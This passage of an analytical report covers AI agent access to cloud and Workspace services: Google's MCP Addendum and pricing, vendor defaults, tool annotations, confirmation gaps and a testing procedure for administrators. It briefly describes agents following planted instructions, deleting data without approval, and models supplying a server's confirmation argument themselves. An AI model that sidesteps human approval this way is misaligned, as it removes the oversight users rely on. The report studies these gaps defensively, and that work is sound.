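Google added the new terms to its general API terms as the Workspace AI Tools Addendum. Smith quotes the main sentence, under which a tool "must use a Google MCP" if it is an AI agent or an AI model drives it. That sentence doesn't mention the command-line tool. gabrielanhaia (2026), in *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1*, reports that Google accepts either MCP or the command-line tool, and Google's announcement presents both as ways to connect agents. A developer who plans to rely on the command-line tool should still check how the Addendum defines "Google MCP".

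Until now, agents have used Workspace's REST APIs, which backup programs and sales software also use. Ordinary software can continue to use them. From 1 February, Google will hold agents that call these APIs directly to the standard tier's limits, even if the developer pays for more. An agent that makes a few hundred calls a day might therefore keep working, but its developer would be breaking the terms, and Google could cut off the tool or suspend the account.

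Google relies on developers to say which of their tools are agents. When they register an application for sign-in, they can tick a box to declare that it uses AI, and the Addendum forbids disguising an agent to avoid the rule. This should work for honest companies, but a criminal with a stolen access token won't tick the box, so the rule does more to prevent accidents and excessive use than to stop attackers. The definition of an agent is broad enough to plausibly cover a personal script that sends someone's inbox to a language model, and according to Smith, Google hasn't addressed hobby use directly.

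Developers got 128 days' notice of billing, more than the 90 Google had promised, but only 69 days' notice of the rule that may force them to rebuild their products.

The Addendum also restricts what developers do with the data. They may process it only for active tasks that the user has authorized, and they must delete it when the user disconnects. They may not use it to train or evaluate models, or to build a product that competes with Workspace. Google can also require them to store certain derived data, including search indexes and user profiles, for no more than 30 days. Under that limit, an assistant that searches last year's contracts would have to rebuild its index every month or work without one.

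### Whether an agent can send mail

Google's documents give different impressions of whether its Gmail server can send mail. A June 2026 version of Google's overview mentions creating drafts but not sending them. A July version of its guide to the Gmail server lists sending, replying and forwarding among the things an agent can do. According to Google's quota page, as Smith quoted it on 26 November, those tools "require partner access and aren't generally available".

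The July guide and the quota page can both be correct, since a server can have a tool that only some developers are allowed to use. Ordinary developers probably still couldn't send mail through the server at the end of November 2026, and Google hadn't said who qualifies as a partner or when everyone else would get the tools. The documentation may have changed again since then, but a developer can check for access by calling the sending tool from an ordinary project, with their own address as the recipient.

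Other gaps affect everyday work. According to Smith, an agent can't revise a Gmail draft after creating it, so a user who asks for a friendlier tone ends up with two drafts. An agent can create a report in Drive but can't move it to the right folder or share it with the team. The Docs, Slides and Tasks servers come much closer to matching the REST APIs.

Withholding the sending tools closes one route for leaks, but the Chat server can send messages and the Calendar server can create events. An agent that can invite outside guests to an event could put private information in the invitation.

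The exception for partners is harder to justify on security grounds alone. Anthropic advertises that its Workspace connector for Claude can send, reply to and forward email, and can move Drive files or put them in the trash. A large AI company's agent can also follow planted instructions. Partner status could still reduce the risk if Google uses it to check a company's defenses, but outsiders can't tell whether it does without published criteria.

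### What a busy agent would pay

*AI*, a newsletter post about the change (Parekh, 2026), summarizes Google's price guide. The free tier allows up to 5,000 MCP requests a day, "per project, per app". On the paid tier, 1,000 requests cost between $0.10 and $0.50, depending on how demanding they are, with discounts for heavy users. Google charges paid-tier developers from their first request, so they lose the free allowance.

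For an agent that makes 60,000 requests a day, a 30-day month comes to 1.8 million requests:

*60,000 × 30 ÷ 1,000 = 1,800 blocks of 1,000 requests*

*1,800 × $0.10 = $180, and 1,800 × $0.50 = $900*

The monthly cost is therefore between $180 and $900 before any discount. If "per app" means that Gmail, Drive and the other Workspace apps each have their own allowance, the eight servers would allow a total of 40,000 free requests a day, but an agent of this size would still exceed the limit for at least one app.

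| Requests a day | Requests a month | Monthly cost before discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (free tier) | 150,000 | $0 |
| 6,000 | 180,000 | $18 to $90 |
| 60,000 | 1.8 million | $180 to $900 |
| 600,000 | 18 million | $1,800 to $9,000 |

Under the plan Google published in May, the same agent would have cost $165 to $825 a month, because Google would have charged only for the 55,000 daily requests above the allowance. Charging from the first request adds $15 to $75 a month.

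These prices are low for most businesses. If each user of an assistant generates 200 requests a day, 60,000 requests a day serve 300 users, at $0.60 to $3 per user each month. The developer probably pays more for the language model. If each result contains 1,000 tokens and the model costs $1 per million input tokens, reading the results of 1,000 requests would cost $1, at least twice Google's fee.

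Rebuilding stored indexes to comply with the 30-day limit could cost much more than ordinary use. Suppose the same 300 users each have 50,000 emails, and reading each email takes one request. Rebuilding the indexes every month would take 15 million requests and cost $1,500 to $7,500, about eight times as much as the assistant's ordinary work. Volume discounts would lower the cost, as would a tool that returns a whole thread at once. But for developers of assistants with long memories, this limit is a bigger concern than the basic price.

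### Google's case and its critics

Google argues that its own servers give customers more control than a general API can. The servers have built-in logs, admin controls and confirmations. Google says they can also return a summary where a REST API would return the raw data, which uses fewer tokens and keeps more of the data inside Workspace.

In *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, Google executives Thota and Calder (2026) make trust and control the theme of the company's announcement for large customers. They put the number of Workspace users at 4 billion. At that scale, even a small proportion of badly behaved agents could affect many people, and most personal Gmail users have no administrator to set limits for them. This is a good reason for Google to be stricter with mail than with cloud servers.

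The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers. Parekh, who quotes the article at length, names three of the critics:

- Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, uses an outside agent to find urgent messages in Gmail and has Claude draft the replies. He said that Google risks driving away its power users, and he worries that Google's own agents will get privileges that others don't.
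- Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the firm might have to leave Gmail. Its own agents create documents and forward travel receipts.
- Peter Liu, a co-founder of Compound, which makes agents for financial services, has to rebuild the connection to his customers' Google calendars. He thinks Google wants everyone on MCP so that it can constrain what agents do.

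Appenzeller's objection is the most concrete. Forwarding is one of the tools Google reserves for partners, so his firm can't keep that agent working just by switching to the new server. He and Liu also have a financial interest in cheap access, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and Liu sells agents. McKenty's complaint is closer to an ordinary customer's.

Google might well accept Liu's description, since any safety default is meant to constrain agents. The disagreement is about who should set the limits. Users used to decide whether an application could send mail by granting it permission, but Google can now overrule them by leaving out the tool for sending it.

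A Google spokesperson told The Information that the change protects user data and Google's infrastructure from automated misuse. The spokesperson also said Google's own agents, including the Gemini business agent it introduced in October, follow the same rules, and that Google is working to close the gap between the old APIs and the new servers. Google said more than 99% of active developers who use agents with Workspace would stay within the free tier.

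For most developers, that figure resolves the complaint about a toll, but it is a share of developers, not users, so the remaining 1% could include the assistants that most people use. The promise of equal rules is also only partly reassuring, because if Google's Gemini team pays Google's Workspace team, the money stays in the company, whereas a competitor would be paying another company. Google also stores the mail already, so it has much less need for the separate index that outside developers would have to keep rebuilding.

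### Slack and Amazon's store

Other companies have restricted outside agents too, and Parekh sees Google's rules as an opening bid in a wider negotiation over who gets paid. Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed its API terms on 29 May 2025. It banned bulk export through the API and barred developers from using the data to train language models or keeping long-term copies of it. It also limited new commercial apps outside its official marketplace to one request for message history a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. Such an app can read at most 21,600 messages a day, so a million would take about 46 days.

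Salesforce described the change as a safeguard for customers' data. Glean, which sells a search tool that covers a company's documents and messages, told its customers that the change would make it harder for them to use their own data. Salesforce sells competing AI products, so both companies had a commercial interest in the argument. Later that year, Slack announced an MCP server and a search interface for AI applications, which let an agent look up messages when it needs them without keeping a copy. Like Google, Slack closed one route for outside developers and offered another that it controls more closely. Slack may have revised these terms since late 2025.

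Slack exempted apps that customers build for themselves, which could still make at least 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages in each. Google's rule, as Smith quotes it, applies to any tool that an AI model drives, and Appenzeller expects it to affect the agents his firm built for its own use.

Amazon owns AWS, but the terms of its online store restrict robots and automated data collection. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent in its browser, complaining that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome user. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. AWS similarly lets an agent use the developer's permissions. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from the store, according to Parekh, and by late November the two companies were in talks about it. Shopify, which provides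 software for online shops, allowed the agent.

| | Google Workspace | Slack | Amazon's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | Agents must use Google's tools from February 2027 | Limits on bulk reading and storage since May 2025 | Amazon blocked Meta's agent in September 2026 |
| Customers' own agents | Covered | Exempt from the new reading limits | No general exemption that Parekh mentions |
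| Route left open | Google's MCP servers and command-line tool | Marketplace apps, search interface and MCP server | Negotiation with Amazon |
| Vendor's competing product | Gemini | Salesforce's AI agents and search | Amazon's shopping assistant |

The difference between Amazon and Shopify makes commercial sense. Amazon sells advertising in its store, and shoppers won't see the ads if an agent goes straight to a product for them. Shopify earns money from merchants' subscriptions and processing their sales, so another source of orders helps it. Amazon could also reasonably worry about wrong purchases and stolen accounts, but Shopify's merchants face those risks too.

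### Choices that fit security, revenue or both

Most of these choices have both a security explanation and a commercial one.

| Choice | Security explanation | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS charges nothing for its server | Customers have less reason to use routes with fewer controls | Agents use more paid resources |
| Google requires its own tools | Logs and confirmations cover more agents | Google can count and charge for requests |
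| Google reserves sending mail for partners | Fewer agents can leak data by email | Large companies have something to negotiate for |
| Google can limit stored indexes to 30 days | Fewer copies of private mail exist | Competing assistants have shorter memories |
| Google bans using the data for competing products | No convincing one | Protects Workspace |
| Google charges from the first request | None beyond discouraging heavy use | More income per paying developer |
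| Slack limits commercial apps but not customers' own | Outside companies hold less customer data | Competing products lose access |

The ban on competing products is the clearest evidence of a commercial motive. A company that copies a customer's calendar to build a competing calendar puts the data at no more risk than one that copies it to build a travel app. But the ban proves only that commercial interests shaped one clause, which is normal in a contract. The security reasons for the other clauses could still be true.

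The fees alone probably don't explain Google's policy. If 1,000 developers each ran an agent of the size calculated above, Google would earn between about $2 million and $11 million a year. Google Cloud, which includes Workspace, had revenue of more than $40 billion in 2024. Google could raise the price once developers depend on the servers. At the announced rates, though, it gains more from controlling the load on its systems and what competing assistants can do than from the fees.

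Google's enforcement of the rule fits some of its security reasons better than others. Slowing agents on the REST APIs helps prevent the large-scale data transfers that Google mentioned in May, but an agent could still send a harmful email, which takes only one request. If Google were mainly worried about individual mistakes, it would have more reason to block those agents from sensitive operations completely.

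The differences within each company are stronger evidence for the commercial explanation. Google Cloud turned on its agent servers automatically, while Google Workspace is reducing the ways agents can get access. Amazon welcomes outside agents on AWS but has blocked one from its store. Both companies give agents more access to services that customers pay for by usage. But security concerns could also explain this pattern, because cloud customers usually have administrators and detailed permission systems, while many Gmail users and shoppers have neither.

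Google could settle some of this by publishing its criteria for partners. The restriction is probably about security if any developer who passes a security audit can get the sending tools, but probably not if Google gives them only to companies that sign commercial deals. Outsiders can also compare what Gemini does in a customer's mailbox with the tools available to other agents. A Gemini feature that sends mail without the same confirmation, or keeps an index for longer than 30 days, would contradict Google's assurance of equal treatment.

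The 1 February deadline will provide more evidence. If Google opens the missing tools before then, most developers can move their agents without losing functions. If it enforces the rule while forwarding and sharing still require partner access, customers such as Andreessen Horowitz will have to give up work their agents already do, and Google will need a better explanation of why partners' agents are safer.

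## How one vendor's defaults reach other products

A vendor's default can end up in products the vendor has never seen when a developer builds on the vendor's toolkit, follows a standard the vendor helped write, or changes a server to get it listed in a directory. There are documented cases of each. Copied setup examples and forks (copies of a program developed separately by someone else) probably spread defaults too, but most of the evidence for this concerns flaws and similar code, not safety settings.

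### Developer tools

Microsoft includes the Azure server in Visual Studio 2026, its main program for writing software, so a developer who installs the Azure component also gets the server. When Microsoft introduced this built-in version, its tools stayed off until the developer selected them in the Copilot chat window. The downloadable server is less strict because its tools work as soon as someone runs the setup command. Once the tools are on, the built-in server presumably allows write access too, because the developer never sees the command where the read-only setting would go.

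Toolkits for building agents can spread a default much further, since one toolkit may be inside thousands of programs. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 16 of them, including toolkits from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In a basic setup, none had an approval step for ordinary MCP tool calls, so programs built with them lack one unless their developers add it. Twelve offered an approval option or a place to add a check. The researchers connected four of the toolkits to a test server and asked the agent to delete a note. All four deleted it without asking for approval.

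A client can also treat particular servers differently by default. Crush, a command-line coding agent, prompts before most MCP calls, but not before calls to five Docker MCP gateway tools. Cherry Studio, a chat application, includes a file server that is off by default. The application prompts before running certain tools on that server but doesn't prompt for servers that users add themselves.

### The specification

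ChatGPT's developer mode follows the specification's cautious assumption about unlabeled tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, a tool without the read-only label counts as a write action, and write actions need confirmation by default. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, also prompts the user unless the labels indicate that a tool is safe. But in 39 of the 41 open-source clients and toolkits that Yao and colleagues examined, a destructive label made no difference to whether the user saw a prompt.

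The specification also lets server developers decide what happens when the client can't show a server's question, and most allow the action to go ahead. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that ask the user for confirmation by default. If the client can't show the question, 38 refuse to act, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation argument that the model can supply.

Some developers leave out confirmation prompts because they expect the client to provide them. According to its instructions, a server that controls QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the open-source clients in the study don't gate those calls.

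Yao and colleagues also estimated how often refusing would disable a tool. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 open-source applications. If the tools refused whenever they couldn't ask the user, either through the client or another way, 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal. Some of those refusals would come after the user had approved the action in the client, because the server can't see that approval. The researchers suggest letting clients declare that they obtain approval, so that servers would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

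### Directory rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory where users can find integrations. Vendors want to be listed, so they may change a server to meet a directory's rules, and the change affects everyone who uses that server, including people with other clients.

Anthropic's directory policy requires a server to provide all applicable annotations for its tools. Its checklist for developers requires every tool to have a title and either `readOnlyHint: true` if it only reads data or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. Anthropic says in its FAQ that missing annotations cause 30% of rejections, more than any other problem.

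OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to explicitly set three labels (read-only, destructive and open-world) to true or false. Developers can't label an action non-destructive just because it can be undone. OpenAI also says that the labels don't replace permission checks or human confirmation for irreversible actions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Required labels | A title and the applicable hint | True or false for each of three hints |
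| Tools that only add data | The checklist has no separate category for them | Not destructive |
| General tools | Anthropic rejects a tool that mixes safe and unsafe web requests | Each operation must be a separate tool |
| Tools that transfer money | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Checks | Automatic scan, with tests of each tool for "Verified" listings | Automated review, with appeals |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules could lead to different labels for the same tool. Suppose a tool creates a new note and changes nothing else. OpenAI would label it non-destructive, in line with the MCP project's advice. A developer following Anthropic's checklist might label it destructive, since it isn't read-only and creating a note arguably modifies data. If a vendor uses the destructive label everywhere, other clients may show unnecessary prompts.

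Both companies' rules also discourage general command tools. Read literally, they would exclude AWS's `call_aws` and Google's `run_gcloud_command`. But the rules apply only to servers listed in the companies' directories. A Claude user can still add a server by its address as a custom connector, which Anthropic hasn't verified.

AiDD, a small productivity app, changed its server to meet these rules. In AiDD's *Response to Anthropic MCP Review Team Feedback*, the developer reports adding annotations to all 11 of the server's tools after Anthropic's reviewers asked for them. AiDD's *ChatGPT App Store Submission Guide* then lists the open-world label as an addition to every tool. The directories changed the labels on the server's tools without changing what the tools can do.

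Directories could also spread labeling mistakes. Anthropic lists new connectors as "Community" after an automatic scan. Its staff test each tool only in connectors that Anthropic selects for "Verified" review, and Anthropic says even verification isn't a security audit. The same catalog serves Anthropic's website, desktop and mobile apps, and Claude Code, so a deletion tool wrongly labeled as read-only could reach users of all of them.

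### How Claude and ChatGPT use the labels

Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time and can require confirmation for destructive ones. The user's settings, the organization's settings and the conversation's permission setting can all change this behavior. According to Anthropic's guide to connectors, an owner in a company account sees a connector's tools grouped by type, such as read-only and write/delete. The owner can set each group or tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users can't override a restriction.

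An owner can therefore stop a company's agents from writing through a connector without knowing anything about its tools. But if the groups depend on the server's labels, a deletion tool mislabeled as read-only could escape the block. An owner can check for this by reading the tool names in the read-only group.

ChatGPT's regular settings are less strict than its developer mode. OpenAI says "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it. Under this option, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be denied. According to OpenAI's guide to app permissions, a user who wants a prompt before every change can choose "Allow read actions" if it is available.

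This gives vendors a reason to label their tools even if they never apply to a directory. StackOne, which supplies connectors for business applications, added annotations throughout its catalog so that clients such as Claude and ChatGPT could decide which tools need approval. Its software generates the labels based on whether each action is recorded as reading, writing, deleting, searching or executing. This is more consistent than writing labels by hand, but an error in the software's rules could mislabel every tool of a given type.

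### Copied examples and forked code

A developer can save a server's setup in a file in a software project, and everyone who copies the project then gets the same setup. If the first developer pasted Microsoft's command for the Azure server, the whole team starts with write access. In late 2025, Claude Code asked users to approve servers from such a file before it used them, but users would still have had to read the configuration to notice that the read-only setting was missing.

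Research on other software suggests that copied examples can spread insecure choices widely. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer and colleagues (2017) checked 1.3 million Android apps for code from the programming site Stack Overflow and found security-related code from the site in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet. A similar study of MCP setup files would show how far vendors' examples have spread. Without one, it is plausible but unproven that insecure defaults spread between agent integrations through copying.

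There is better evidence that developers copy the servers' code. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,508 MCP repositories and included a manual check of a sample of similar pairs. Depending on the similarity measure, 60% or 85% of the most similar pairs were real copies. These figures cover only pairs that already looked alike, so they don't mean that most MCP servers are copies. The comparison also covered code in general, so it doesn't show whether settings such as read-only mode were kept in the copies.

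A fork can keep a flaw after the original project fixes it or is abandoned. In June 2025, the security company Trend Micro reported a flaw in Anthropic's example server for SQLite databases that let an attacker insert database commands. By then, people had forked the collection containing the server more than 5,000 times. Anthropic had archived the server and didn't plan to fix it. Many of those forks were probably never used, and the collection also held other servers, so the number of vulnerable copies in use was likely much smaller.

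Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, had a safety setting meant to limit the agent to one repository. Versions before 2025.12.17 didn't enforce that limit properly, according to *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Anyone who forked an earlier version would have to copy the fix into their own code for the limit to work.

Developers can also change a default when they fork a program. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, prompts the user before MCP calls by default. Qwen Code, which began as a fork of Gemini CLI, has a model judge the calls instead.

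### What studies of MCP servers found

The first large study of MCP servers, by Hasan and colleagues in 2025, examined the security of 1,899 servers and how well developers maintained them, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). Later studies looked more closely at what the servers' tools do and how vendors label those tools.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyze it or change something. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Tools that change something made up 36% of the total, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period.

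Official servers provided 8,469 of the tools, or about 5%, but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, or about 58%. A default in one official server can therefore reach many more people than one in a typical community server. Among servers from registered companies, tools that change something rose from 21% to 71% of downloads.

That increase is only limited evidence about access to customer data. Much of it came from tools for controlling browsers and computers, such as Microsoft's Playwright. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, even if the agent never used most of them. The download figures also leave out hosted servers, which users don't download.

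Estimates of how many tools have annotations vary widely. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested tool lists from every hosted server in the official MCP registry and received lists covering 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. Nearly three-quarters of the tools had at least one annotation, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and had filled in all four annotation labels on every one.

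Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried once to start each of 400 randomly chosen local servers without supplying credentials, and only 195 started. Of the 194 that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none, which suggests that developers decide whether to annotate a whole server rather than individual tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found a much lower annotation rate in its sample.

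| Sample | Tools with annotations |
|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, hosted servers, July 2026 | 74.0% |
| The same servers without the largest publisher | 52.8% |
| Afsar, well-known servers chosen by hand | 58.5% |
| Afsar, local servers drawn at random, August 2026 | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities*, 1,856 tools | 17.5% |

Afsar's two samples show that studying only well-known servers overstates how common labeling is. One publisher's template can also spread to many tools. The largest publisher in the hosted sample used a combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world) that appeared on 39.9% of all the tools in the study, but on only 7.3% when that publisher was excluded.

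Trofimov and Novikov found that developers had labeled only 3.1% of tools as destructive. The share that is actually destructive is probably higher, since 36% of the tools in Stein's sample could change something. However, many of those changes would only add data.

A label can also be wrong. In the sample by Yao and colleagues, about 5% of destructive tools ran without confirmation from the server and were labeled read-only or non-destructive. The researchers' method for finding destructive tools missed many, and including those raised the figure to at least 10.6%. Some of these labels may have been reasonable, because the researchers used language models to classify tools as destructive, and human reviewers considered some of the actions reversible. Written tool descriptions can be wrong too. According to *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), they may simply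 stop matching the code as a server changes.

Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (uncertainty range 82% to 95%). Most of the rest accept a confirmation argument that the model can set. In 160 test runs where the user had asked for a deletion, one model included that argument on its first attempt 135 times, before the server had requested it.

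With both tools and applications on their default settings, 60.7% of the pairs of destructive tools and open-source applications had no enforced human approval. Adding seven commercial applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%. These percentages count every pair equally, so they don't measure how often real users aren't asked for approval.

The clients could close most of this gap if they all prompted before every tool not labeled as read-only or non-destructive, which would cut the share without approval from 60.7% to 5.4%. If they only added support for showing questions from servers, the share would fall to 56.7%, because few servers send any. But the first change would also produce many more prompts, including for 83% of the tools that looked destructive but weren't, up from about a third. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many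 prompts, so some of the benefit would probably disappear.

None of these studies directly compares the safety defaults of official and community servers, and a server's popularity is a poor substitute for that comparison. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which covered 21,643 registry entries, found popularity to be at best a weak sign of security. Yao and colleagues found that 43% of tools flagged as destructive in the 200 most popular repositories had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step, compared with 34% in the rest.

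### What happened when vendors changed older defaults

Amazon S3's defaults used to depend on how a customer created a bucket. Since 2018, S3 had blocked public access by default for buckets created in the web console, but not for those created through the API or the command line, according to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022). Railway's deletion delay had a similar gap before the PocketOS incident. Agents mostly use APIs, so they are likely to get the weaker default in such cases.

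AWS announced in December 2022 that it would block public access on all new buckets, giving customers almost four months' notice. It began the change on 5 April 2023 and completed it in every region by 28 April (AWS, 2023). Existing buckets stayed as they were.

In *State of Cloud Security* (2024), the monitoring software vendor Datadog reported that the share of its customers' buckets protected by a public access block had risen from 73% to 79% in a year. Datadog thought AWS's new default was one likely reason. But the share open to the public barely changed, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024. Some of those buckets were probably public on purpose, for example to hold images for a website. The new default seems to have prevented new mistakes but done little to fix old ones.

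GitHub made a similar change on 2 February 2023. Its automated workflows, which test and publish code, receive a temporary token for the repository they run in. These tokens had write access by default, but GitHub made them read-only for new organizations and new personal repositories. Existing organizations and repositories kept their settings. New repositories in an existing organization inherited its setting, so projects created years later could still have the old default.

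Before the 2023 change, very few people had restricted these tokens. In *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, Koishybayev and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows and found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. GitHub had only allowed people to limit a workflow's token since April 2021, so many had had little time to do it. The study doesn't show what the 2023 change achieved, but it is strong evidence that people leave a permissive default in place.

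In both cases, the company made a default safer for new resources but didn't change it for existing customers, because a sudden restriction could have broken websites or workflows that depended on the old setting. The 2026 changes at AWS and Google Cloud instead opened agent access, including for existing customers. Giving an agent more access rarely breaks anything immediately, so customers are less likely to notice or complain.

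A vendor that wants to make write access optional could follow the S3 example and start only new connections in read-only mode, which would avoid breaking existing agents. But as the GitHub case shows, old settings can last for years unless the vendor also asks existing customers to review them.

### Law and official guidance

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell digital products "with a secure by default configuration", unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a custom-made product. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but the requirement for secure defaults doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaches the duty on defaults can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

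The Act doesn't specify whether an agent integration with write access is secure by default. A regulator could reasonably object to a database server that lets an agent delete tables by default. The vendor could answer that the customer's permissions already limit what the agent can do. Technical standards or court decisions may eventually settle the question.

Whether the Act covers an integration depends partly on where it runs:

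- A local server is software that a customer installs, so the Act can cover it. Open-source software that a company doesn't earn money from is mostly exempt. However, the Act's introduction counts offering a platform that brings in money through other services as a sign of commercial activity. AWS gives its local servers away but earns money from the resources agents use, so it may not qualify for the exemption.
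- A hosted server that customers reach without installing anything from the vendor is probably outside the Act, which doesn't generally cover standalone online services. The EU's NIS2 Directive applies to cloud providers, but it concerns how they manage their own security risks and sets no defaults for agents.
- A hosted server can be covered if it is part of a product. AWS's local proxy can't do its job without the hosted AWS MCP Server, and AWS develops both. The hosted server might therefore count as what the Act calls "remote data processing".

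This limit matters more as vendors move to hosted servers. The share of MCP registry entries available only as hosted servers rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between 14 July and 22 August 2026, according to Afsar.

The Act also treats older products much as AWS treated older buckets. A product on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the requirement on defaults only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterward. Vendors update MCP servers often, so they may disagree with regulators about which updates are substantial modifications.

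The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published guidance on secure defaults in April 2023 and expanded it that October. CISA recommends that vendors ship products with safe settings and publish a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of relaxing them, instead of the "hardening guide" many vendors publish to explain how to make a product safer. If Microsoft applied this to the Azure server, the server would start in read-only mode and the instructions would explain when to allow writing.

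CISA followed this in May 2024 with a voluntary pledge that covers both cloud services and installed software. AWS, Google and Microsoft were among the signers. Its goals include wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords, but none covers what an agent may do after connecting.

Singapore published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The advice applies equally to local and hosted servers. But the framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that use agents, so a vendor can keep write access on by default and leave its customers to follow the advice.

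## Assessing an integration before connecting it

Because vendors leave many limits for the customer to set, an administrator should test an integration before a developer connects it to anything important. The procedure below takes about an afternoon. It needs a test account or project, a bucket containing one harmless file, and the client the developers will use, since clients differ in when they prompt the user.

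### Before connecting

The first step is to confirm the publisher by following the link to the server from the vendor's own documentation, not from a search result. The link should lead to an address on the vendor's domain, such as `aws-mcp.us-east-1.api.aws` or `storage.googleapis.com`, or to a package under the vendor's name, such as `@azure/mcp`, with a repository that the vendor still updates. A package with a similar name, such as `@azure-mcp/server`, or a repository that the vendor has archived fails this check.

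Catalogs can make an abandoned repository look healthy. Archestra, a catalog of MCP servers, gives Microsoft's old Azure repository full marks for community, dependency management and deployment. Microsoft's notice that development has moved elsewhere is further down the repository's catalog page.

The next step is to list the tools and save the list in a file. Google's servers return their lists without a sign-in, so the administrator can do this before granting any access. In Kiro, AWS's coding agent, the command `/tools` shows the AWS server's list. The Azure server shows one tool per service by default, so the administrator needs to start it in `all` mode for this step.

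The result is good if each tool's description makes clear whether the tool only reads. If a description leaves this unclear, or the list includes a general command tool, the administrator will have to use permissions to limit what the agent can do. Vendors' categories also need checking. Google's local storage server turns on only "safe" tools by default, but these include tools that create new objects, according to the package description reproduced by Socket, a software security company. That default would be too permissive for an agent that should change nothing.

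### Connecting and making two requests

The next step is to connect with a test identity that can read and write in the test bucket but has no access to real data. The first thing to check is which identity the agent is using. On AWS, the tester can ask it to run `aws sts get-caller-identity` through `call_aws`. The output should name the test identity, not the administrator.

An administrator can easily test the wrong identity by preparing a restricted local profile and then approving the agent in a browser signed in to a different role. In Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server*, the tester gave the local credentials no permissions, then approved the connection in a browser signed in to a role with full administrator access, and the AWS server used the browser's role.

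The Azure server looks for credentials in several places and uses the first it finds. It checks environment variables before the account from `az login`, so an old variable can override the account the administrator just signed in with. One way to check which account the server is using is to request a storage account that the test identity shouldn't be able to see.

The administrator can test a harmless read by asking the agent to open the test file, and a harmless change by asking it to write a second small file to the same bucket. The change needs two attempts, one while the test identity has permission to write and one after the restrictions are in place. Without the first attempt, the administrator can't tell whether a later refusal came from the restrictions or from a mistyped bucket name.

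The first attempt also shows who has to approve a change. Ideally, the client shows a person the full request, including the bucket's name, and waits for an answer. A bad result is a file that appears without approval, or a prompt that gives only the tool's name. If developers use an automatic approval mode, the test needs to be run in that mode.

The second attempt should return an error from the permission system, such as `AccessDenied`. If the model declines to try, the restrictions remain untested, and the model might still comply with a differently worded request. The MCP Inspector, a testing program that sends tool calls without a model, avoids this problem.

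### Finding the log entries and revoking access

After a few minutes, a search of the logs should find an entry for the read, the successful change and the refused one, each with the identity, the operation and the bucket or file. If only the successful change appeared, the company would have no record of what an agent had read.

AWS log entries can seem to be missing for two reasons. The client shows the tool as `aws___call_aws`, but AWS logs it as `call_aws`, so a search for the longer name may find nothing. Reads of individual files never appear in CloudTrail's Event history, even after the customer turns on logging for them. AWS tells customers to set up a trail, which saves these entries separately, and to look there.

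The final step is to revoke the agent's access on the vendor's side and have the agent repeat the read. The read should fail, although permission changes can take several minutes to apply. Deleting the server from the client's configuration doesn't revoke access, because the credential still works.

With AWS's browser sign-in, a test read may keep working for up to an hour after you revoke access, so the test should include the emergency rule that denies requests from that session. Attaching the rule to the agent's role should also stop the client from renewing its access, because AWS revokes refresh tokens when a policy attached to the identity changes.

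On Google Cloud, it is better to remove the MCP Tool User role from the test identity than to disable the Cloud Storage API, because disabling the API would also break any other software in the project that relies on it. On Azure, the equivalent step is to remove the test identity's role assignments.

### One goal at three vendors

Suppose the company wants an agent that can inspect storage but change nothing, with every call recorded. The table counts the default settings an administrator would have to change. A setting is included if leaving it at its default would defeat the goal even after the others were changed. A call counts as recorded if the logs show what the agent read and that an agent read it. The counts are based on the author's reading of the vendors' documentation, not on a test.

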